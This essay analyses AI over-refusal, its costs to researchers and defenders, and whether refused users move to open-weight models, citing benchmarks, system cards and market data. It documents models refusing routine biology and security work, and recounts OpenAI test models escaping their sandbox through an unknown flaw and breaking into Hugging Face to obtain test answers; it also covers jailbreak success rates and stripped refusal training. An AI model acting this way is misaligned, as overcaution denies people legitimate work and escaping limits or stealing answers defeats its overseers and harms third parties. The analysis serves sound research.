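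Biologists increasingly give AI models whole tasks, with data files and software tools, rather than single questions. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests models on this kind of work by mixing routine research tasks with tasks that hide a biological hazard. The models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, according to LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. Refusals depended on the wording of a request rather than the biology, so models could refuse a harmless task because of an alarming keyword but miss a hazard inside a protein structure file. In such cases, the restriction slows researchers down while improving safety very little.

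### A Lassa fever vaccine and three chatbots

After a resurgence of Lassa fever, a viral disease, Nigeria's government called on researchers to develop vaccines. One scientist who responded works with phages, viruses that infect bacteria. The scientist planned to use the genomes of Lassa strains circulating in Nigeria to choose epitopes, the fragments of a virus that the immune system recognises, then display them on phages and test those phages as a vaccine.

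The scientist asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited what they would provide. DeepSeek helped with the design, and the scientist now has epitopes ready to test.

We can't estimate how often this happens from one person's experience, and we don't know the exact prompts or whether DeepSeek's advice was good. But the case shows the difference between over-refusal and undertreatment. Many policies would treat detailed help with a dangerous virus as dual-use, so an auditor might mark both refusals as correct, but the scientist still lost access to two of the three models while working on a disease that was spreading nearby.

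### What Anthropic's own figures include

In the system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries to the model at launch, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Both statements can be true because they describe different parts of the system. The model seldom refused, but separate filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, caught biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. But Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests set off the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

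In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology filter and cut these fallbacks by about 85%. That is a relative figure, so fallbacks could have dropped from 20% of biology queries to 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%. It is also an average across very different users. People asking about symptoms or lab results gained a lot, but the filter still caught questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

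The same split appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is limited to vetted users. The card's finding that the model "rarely over-refused" comes from tests of Mythos, so it doesn't account for the extra filters that most customers face. Anthropic kept this division in its November release (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

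For security work, Anthropic did use real traffic, sampling security-related conversations with two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. An AI grader picked out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. Real conversations are a better test than invented prompts, and these included some of the tasks that caused the students trouble, such as incident response and defensive configuration.

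The defensive sample has two weaknesses. If the AI grader misclassifies a defender as an attacker, the conversation drops out of the sample, so blocking it doesn't count as an error. The sample also leaves out people who had already given up on using Claude for security work.

Anthropic also blocks some legitimate work on purpose. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, but not in compiled programs, where the original code is usually unavailable and attackers have more to gain. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs. Blocking them is comparable to undertreating pain patients, but it isn't a false positive because the filter is working as Anthropic intended.

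Over-refusal doesn't fall steadily from one model to the next. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate security requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider safety margin on cyber requests while the company works to reduce false positives. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, but Anthropic ran that test without the additional safeguards it applies in production.

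The students' problem with authorisation may have eased, at least with Claude. Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Anthropic lists this as a fault, because it also helps people who lie about being authorised.

### Work that nobody counts

The harm from a refusal depends on what the user does next. One user rewords the question and gets an answer thirty seconds later, another spends the afternoon doing the job by hand, and a third drops the project. Most benchmarks count all three equally in their refusal rates because they record a single response to a single prompt. Campbell and colleagues point out that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may be worse off than people. An agent may not be able to reword the request, and it could leave a system exposed while reporting that the job is done.

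Work that people never attempt is even harder to measure. A biologist who has heard that Fable 5 blocks biology may never try it, and so generates no refusals. If the most frustrated users leave first, the provider's measured false-positive rate could fall without any change to the filter, because the remaining traffic would contain fewer requests that the filter wrongly blocks.

We also don't know how valuable the lost work was. A blocked homework question counts the same in a refusal rate as a blocked question from a hospital during a cyberattack. The students' competition offered a rare chance to measure the effect of refusals, because every team received a score. Campbell and colleagues describe a plan to compare each team's refusal rate with its score, but they report no result.

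Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so any gap between their scores should come mostly from the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computing tasks, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The filters therefore hinder ordinary programmers too, though a benchmark score can't be converted into hours or money.

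The opioid research had a similar gap, since researchers could see in insurance records when a patient's dose fell but not how much pain followed. AI companies are better placed to fill theirs. When Anthropic loosened its biology filter in August 2026, it created a natural experiment like the OxyContin reformulation, but in reverse. The company could check whether biologists whose requests had triggered fallbacks then finished more of their tasks, and whether people who had stopped asking about biology started again.

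## Do refused users move to open-weight models?

Some do, but nobody has measured how many. In the best-documented case, a company investigating a cyberattack switched to an open-weight model because hosted models blocked its defensive work. Larger datasets show that people dislike refusals and that some open-weight models are gaining users quickly, but not that refusals cause the growth. Open-weight models are also much cheaper, which would attract customers even if hosted models never refused.

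### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well a group of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, could break into computer systems (OpenAI, 2026). To see the most they could do, the company had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it applies to customers. The models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test answers, and broke into its servers to get them.

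The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset let the attacker run code on one machine, then collect credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded events.

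They first tried hosted models, but the analysis required sending many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and said they "refused a large part of that work". The models' safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

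Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The staff used the model to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, neither company knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI worked this out on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they no longer worked. OpenAI disclosed this the next day and announced that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, a form of vetted access. Hugging Face therefore had a hosted model it could use for security work within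 about a week of the refusals.

Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 is a clear case of a legitimate user moving to an open-weight model after a refusal. Privacy mattered too, because running the model in-house kept the attacker's data and the credentials inside the company. But Hugging Face called this a second benefit, and it had already tried to send the logs to hosted models, so privacy alone evidently wouldn't have made it switch.

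Hugging Face also has a business interest in the story, because it benefits when more developers use open-weight models. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) describes it as an open-source AI platform. OpenAI has confirmed that Hugging Face was using open models for the investigation, but the account of the refusals comes from Hugging Face. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was designed to route cybersecurity queries to an older model, which makes the account believable.

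The company wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Its co-founder Clement Delangue went further on social media and called for all defenders to have more powerful models without restrictions.

Few organisations could have switched as easily as Hugging Face, which had powerful computers and staff who work with open-weight models every day. In comments on the company's disclosure, one reader asked whether a small firm would need a very expensive server to do the same, and another replied that four compact machines would be enough. A hospital with neither the machines nor the expertise would probably have gone without help. The same refusal can therefore lead to substitution or undertreatment, depending on an organisation's equipment and expertise.

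### Security researchers who looked elsewhere

Later that month, TechCrunch published interviews with offensive-security researchers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find flaws before criminals do. According to the article's opening, which appears in OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, limits meant for malicious hackers now hinder both these researchers and ordinary network defenders. Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, writes that models may refuse to analyse how an attacker could exploit a flaw even when the product's owner has authorised the work.

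Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that some of these researchers have left American models for open-weight ones, including Chinese models. They also like being able to adapt the models and run them locally, so refusals don't fully explain the switch, even in their case.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, writes in The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* that his team recently had an experience similar to Hugging Face's. The scientist working on a Lassa fever vaccine got more help from DeepSeek than from ChatGPT or Claude. Like Wyrick's stories of pain patients, these accounts show that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Journalists look for people with complaints, so they are less likely to hear from researchers who reword a question and carry on.

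Some teams may also switch before a model has ever refused them. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research arm, Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models slow the response to live attacks. He urges security teams to move towards "operational sovereignty", which means relying less on AI that somebody else can restrict. Hugging Face similarly advises preparing a model in advance. A team that follows this advice has switched because of refusals, but no provider's log will contain the refusal.

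### How users rate refusals

Several researchers have studied refusals with data from LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better answer or declares a tie.

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt and two answers. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a program that sorted the rest. The program distinguished between ethical refusals, where a model declines because a request seems harmful or inappropriate; technical refusals, where the model lacks some ability or information; and disclaimers, where a model adds a warning but still attempts the task. On answers not used in training, its labels matched the hand labels 88% of the time.

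| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 8% of comparisons between two models, and 4% when the other model gave a normal answer. Answers with an ethical warning did as well as normal answers, so people seem to mind being refused help much more than being lectured. They were more forgiving of refusals when the prompt was clearly harmful, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed their request.

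Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LMArena data to study how refusals affect competition between language models. They estimated a discrete choice model, a standard economic method for inferring how much people value each feature of a product from the choices they make. The features here were the quality of a language model's answers and the chance that it would refuse. With these estimates, they could simulate each language model's market share under different refusal policies.

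Refusals can make a weaker model the better choice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user values a closed model's answers at 10, an open-weight model's answers at 7, and a refusal at 0. Neither model refuses harmless prompts, so the user prefers the closed model for those. If the closed model refuses 40% of risky prompts and the open-weight model refuses 5%, the expected value of a risky prompt is 6 with the closed model and 6.65 with the open-weight one.

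In Kireyev and Vitorino's estimates, proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they also refused more, which let lower-quality open models compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same refusal policy, the proprietary models could gain market share.

This is the most direct quantitative evidence that refusals shift use towards open models, but it comes from a simulation. It also covers risky prompts in general, and people who send them for legitimate work may be more or less willing to switch than those who don't.

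### Why preferring an answer is not the same as changing provider

When LMArena users vote for the other answer over a refusal, they show that the refusal was unwelcome, but not that they would go to the trouble of switching models. On LMArena, the other answer is free and already on the screen. To switch, a user who gets a refusal at work has to find another model, perhaps pay for it, and check that the employer allows it. Running an open-weight model privately also takes hardware and some skill. Many people will reword the question or do without.

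Refusals are also a small part of users' experience. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals made up 2.7% of answers and won 28 percentage points less often than normal answers, so replacing them all with normal answers would raise a typical model's overall win rate by less than one percentage point. That gives most people little reason to leave a provider they otherwise like, though refusals could be a strong reason for a malware analyst whose requests are refused far more often.

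Users who do leave may choose another hosted model. Lisk (2026), a student at New York University, studied demand on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface. He treated open and proprietary models as separate groups and estimated that customers switch much more readily within each group than between them, even though changing models on OpenRouter takes little technical effort.

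Lisk's data ran from August 2025 to February 2026 and covered ordinary demand rather than reactions to refusals. Customers unhappy with one company's prices can switch to another closed model, but all the leading closed models may refuse to help with an exploit. Users are therefore probably more likely to switch to open-weight models after a refusal than after a price rise, though how much more likely is unknown.

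### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Sudden losses of access are better evidence of how people behave, because they affect many users at once for reasons unrelated to their work. The first large one began on 1 April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and lasted until late April.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared Italians with people in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after. Overall, the Italians' output did not change significantly, although they resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers became more productive for a couple of days, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

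Many Italians seem to have kept using ChatGPT after the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in the following days, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky could not see how many people used a VPN to reach ChatGPT, and these figures cover all Italian internet users, not just programmers. Still, pain patients mostly didn't have the option of getting round a restriction instead of finding a substitute. After a refusal, the closest equivalent to using a VPN is jailbreaking the model or rewording the prompt.

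The ban's effect on output is uncertain. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) estimated that the output of about 8,000 professional users fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. The 2024 paper replaced this earlier version of the research. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found an immediate fall of 8.7%, and noted that people who evade the ban make its measured effect look smaller.

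We can't tell from these estimates whether people moved to open-weight models. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, as well as hosted chatbots such as Claude and Google's Bard. Open-weight models were also much weaker in 2023, so even if few Italians tried one then, users may behave differently now.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A more relevant test came on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, when the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig records that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, but its other models remained available. Access returned on 1 July. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), legal commentators noted that this was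 the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to a running AI model, rather than on chip shipments or weight transfers.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment. Anthropic's coding tool can add the model's name to work it helps produce. Hua found 297 developers on GitHub who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, and tracked the models named in their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code).

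While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of these labelled pull requests named it. During the suspension, 74.6% named Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next best available model. The developers did not slow down. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day, labelled or not, before Fable 5's release and 5.0 during the suspension. Hua also did not find a significant change in the share of pull requests that developers merged into their projects within a week.

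The developers who kept using Claude therefore had a good substitute from the same provider and little reason to look further. But Hua identified models only from Claude's own labels. A developer who moved entirely to GLM-5.2 would not appear in these percentages, so we can't tell from the study how many people left for open-weight models.

The change also lasted beyond the suspension. After Fable 5 returned, it appeared in only 26.9% of the developers' labelled pull requests. Some developers may have found Opus 4.8 good enough. But according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal blog, Fable 5 also came back with a tighter usage limit and an automatic fallback to Opus 4.8 for coding and debugging.

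That post also tallies OpenRouter traffic by developer, which does include moves between companies. The figures below are shares of the tokens (word fragments) that users sent to the models.

| Developer | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Xiaomi | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| Google | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
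| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Tencent | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| MiniMax | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |

The figures don't establish the post's conclusion that GLM took most of the 3.1 percentage points that Anthropic lost after the suspension. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent together lost 9.3 points over the same period, three times as much as Anthropic. GLM may have taken most of its new users from other Chinese developers, which would fit Lisk's finding that customers who switch mostly stay within the open or the proprietary group.

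Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 within days of the suspension, which makes the effects of the two events hard to separate. Daily traffic suggests that the new model is the more likely explanation. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, traffic to Z.ai's older model was 50 billion tokens, below its usual 63 billion. Z.ai's traffic jumped to 262 billion on the Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 first appeared on OpenRouter. If many Fable 5 users had been eager to switch to any available open-weight model, we would expect some increase on the Monday.

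The rise in GLM's share and the fall in Anthropic's both look smaller on closer inspection. The daily figures imply that GLM's share before the release was about 1.3% in the week of the suspension, not zero. Anthropic's total traffic was higher in late June (5.6 trillion tokens) than in the week before it released Fable 5 (roughly 4.6 trillion). Its share fell partly because the whole market had grown.

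Even a large rise in GLM's share would not mean that many people had moved beyond a provider's control, because OpenRouter's customers generally send their requests to a company that runs the model and can still monitor or refuse what they send. These figures exclude anyone who runs an uncensored copy at home.

A suspension also removes a whole model for a short time, while a refusal blocks one kind of work, perhaps permanently. Most of Hua's developers could switch to Opus 4.8, which did the same job. Hugging Face could not, because Opus was one of the models that had refused. Users are most likely to turn to open-weight models when every good hosted alternative has the same safeguards.

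### Price, privacy and control

Price is the main rival explanation for the growth of open-weight models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* finds that open models are about 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same ability. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, although Fable 5 was also the stronger model.

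Prices per token can exaggerate the savings, because some models use more tokens to do the same job. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) puts the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A company that makes millions of requests would still save a lot of money at that price, even if a hosted model had never refused any of them.

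Timing is also evidence against refusals as the main cause. *Quantitative Analysis* found that the four Chinese developers with the most traffic already had two-thirds of the OpenRouter total in the first week of June, before the Fable 5 suspension and the Hugging Face attack. Most of what developers do on such a service is ordinary work that no safeguard blocks, and a large discount is a simpler reason to choose a model for it. Refusals could still have contributed, because hosted models were already refusing requests by then.

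Some organisations care more about privacy and customisation than price. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gives examples in a report that is otherwise critical of open models' safeguards. A browser company might use an open model on the customer's device so that personal data never leaves it, and a bank might adapt one to summarise regulatory filings. A hosted model wouldn't suit the browser company even if it never refused a request, because the data would have to leave the device.

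The June suspension added another reason to switch, fear of losing access. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Gordon that companies and governments would explore models from outside the United States until Washington made its criteria clear. Z.ai made the same argument in its marketing, telling potential customers that a handful of rules should not be able to take frontier AI away from them. This fear results from restriction rather than refusals, so a provider that eliminated over-refusals could still lose a foreign customer who worries that the government will cut off the service.

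These motives are hard to separate because they add to each other. Suppose a security team has been considering GLM-5.2 for months because it is cheap, and installs it on the day Claude refuses to read a log file. The team would probably attribute the switch to the refusal, while its finance department would point to the price. To judge how much the refusal mattered, we need to know whether the team would have stayed with Claude if Claude had read the file.

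### The missing switching share

No study has measured what share of refused users switch to open-weight models because of the refusal. Calculating it would require knowing how many people had a legitimate request refused, how many of them then moved to an open-weight model, and how many would have moved anyway. Pasch measured dislike of refusals, and Kireyev and Vitorino simulated market shares. Hua observed a real loss of access but had data only on Claude. The OpenRouter tally covers many companies, but it counts tokens, not people, and doesn't record refusals.

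Opioid researchers had better evidence on switching, partly because Cicero and Ellis asked people in drug treatment what they did after OxyContin was reformulated. A similar survey of security professionals and biologists would be cheap. It would share the opioid survey's weakness, since the people easiest to find are likely to have had the most trouble, but even a rough figure would be an improvement.

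A company like OpenRouter could measure this better, because it handles requests to both closed and open models. It could check whether a customer whose request Claude refused sent the same request to GLM-5.2 a few minutes later. Comparing these customers with others who made similar requests but got an answer would help to separate switching caused by refusals from switching caused by price. This would still miss people who run models on their own machines and teams that switched before being refused.

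Researchers would also have to decide what counts as switching. Someone who moves from pills to heroin usually changes their main source of the drug, but a programmer can send one question to an open-weight model and return to Claude for the next. One analyst quoted in the *Quantitative Analysis* post expects developers to use GLM-5.2 for "partial routing, not overnight replacement". For AI, the share of refused tasks that move to an open-weight model may therefore be a better measure than the share of people who do. By that measure, Hugging Face switched for one investigation, even though it gained access to OpenAI's models for security work a few days later.

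## How much less safe are the models they move to?

The leading open-weight models help with hacking tasks that many hosted models refuse, and no provider can monitor a copy that someone runs on their own machine. They are also roughly four to seven months behind the best hosted models at cyberattacks. These differences matter a great deal if the user is an attacker, but if the user is legitimate, as Hugging Face was, most of the added risk falls on the user and on anyone whose data the user holds.

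"Less safe" can mean that a model refuses fewer requests, that nobody oversees its use, or that it is more capable of doing harm. A small model that refuses nothing may still be too weak to be useful to a criminal. Leading open-weight models refuse less and nobody oversees their use, but for now their weaker abilities partly offset the added risk.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face had turned to. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

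The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with attacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working attack, without any openly malicious framing.

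GLM-5.2 therefore seems to respond much more to what users say about their purpose than to the task itself. This suits honest defenders better than the older hosted models that the student teams used, which refused requests that resembled an attack even when the student explained the reason. But GLM-5.2's approach gives little protection against attackers, who can leave their aims unstated.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in CAISI's tests, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so we can't tell how much they would help someone trying to cause harm.

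CAISI tested the American models with their providers' filters switched on, and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no filters added. That is a fair comparison for someone choosing between a hosted model and a private copy, but it may make GLM-5.2 look less safe than it would be on a service whose operator adds filters. But CAISI tried to get around the refusals only through prompting. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusal training itself, so a determined user could get at least as much out of the model as CAISI did.

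Its successor, GLM-5.3, did no better in a test published by Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic makes Claude and has a commercial reason to stress this difference, though the researchers acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

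Hosted models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can still fix their models, while Z.ai can't fix copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures the capability gap in months. It compares the release date of each open-weight model with that of the closed model it matched.

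The first of two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do the easiest, while the hardest required ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

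The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step route to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it used only a few ranges, and because a model that stalls might lack hacking skill or might be unable to follow a long plan.

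Together, the tests showed a gap of four to seven months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. The estimate covers only cyber skills, and AISI thinks it may slightly underestimate the open-weight models because the researchers did not tune their setup to each one.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lower price partly offsets their weaker performance, because an attacker can afford more attempts.

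A few months can make a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 fell well short of them. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 solved 39% of a set of hard hacking puzzles, compared with 66% for Mythos Preview and 71% for GPT-5.5.

### Kimi K3 and the hardest attacks

The British and American institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the model's results on The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run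 any program on the victim's machine. The table combines the institutes' figures with more precise ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
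| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. It completed the whole range in one of ten attempts, which the institutes take as evidence that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. The strongest closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten. The range was built with a route to full control and has no defenders, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-run hospital.

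The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak at cyber tasks because it was trained on Claude's answers. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of distillation, or training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block most advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few examples of such work. If this is right, safeguards on a hosted model also slowed the development of a dangerous skill in the models that users might switch to. But the theory is based on an accusation and a pattern in test scores, and Moonshot's next release suggests that any such protection may be brief.

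### The gap since July

The most capable open-weight and closed models have both improved quickly since the Kimi K3 tests. In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI compared the two using its own index of cyber benchmarks. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on the index, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the same figure in *The Epoch Brief*. It is at the upper end of AISI's range, but Epoch used different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap had widened.

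AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) that Moonshot's newest open-weight model matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the level of skill available to everyone had risen. Anyone can now download a model that performs about as well on these tests as Mythos 5, which Anthropic was keeping from the general public a few months earlier.

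*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives more detail. The first range was a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro took it over in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, where the attacker starts outside the network without a password, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did. A successful run with Kimi cost about $42. Ten attempts per model are too few to rule out a moderate difference between them.

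Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, even though AISI tested it through Moonshot's own hosted service, where the company could have added filters. A hosted model is safer than a private copy only if the host uses its control over the service.

Moonshot had announced in October that it had reduced the model's ability to carry out attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Nobody outside the company knows how the model would have done without that effort, so AISI's result doesn't show that it failed. AISI also didn't test how well the model turns software flaws into working attacks, which may be where Moonshot's changes had the most effect.

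The best closed models are still well ahead. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest range, a more secure network with no planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models took over that network in every completed run. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models will probably reach this level of skill during 2027.

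Some open-weight models are much less capable than Kimi or GLM. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam, released in November, with a dozen other open models and rates Beam's effect on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons as limited. This is the developer's own judgement, but it suggests that a user who moves to an open-weight model doesn't necessarily gain access to dangerous abilities.

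However, most of these comparisons are misleading for a user whose request has been refused. The testers switched off the filters on the American models to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers use them with the filters on. If Claude won't analyse an attack, a model six months behind is much more useful for that job, to attackers as well as defenders. The capability gap makes the public safer only if the stronger hosted model would have refused the attacker or its provider would have caught them.

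### Thousands of uncensored models

If an open-weight model still refuses some requests, users can remove its refusal training or download an uncensored copy that someone else has made. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a study from 10a Labs, counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. People had compressed most of the repackaged copies to run on ordinary computers.

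The copies make the supply hard to cut off. Three accounts produced 52% of them, and Hugging Face no longer hosts one of those accounts or its models. But other people had already copied many of its files to different accounts and sites. The supply is also growing faster. People published about 89 new originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterward, when the process became much easier.

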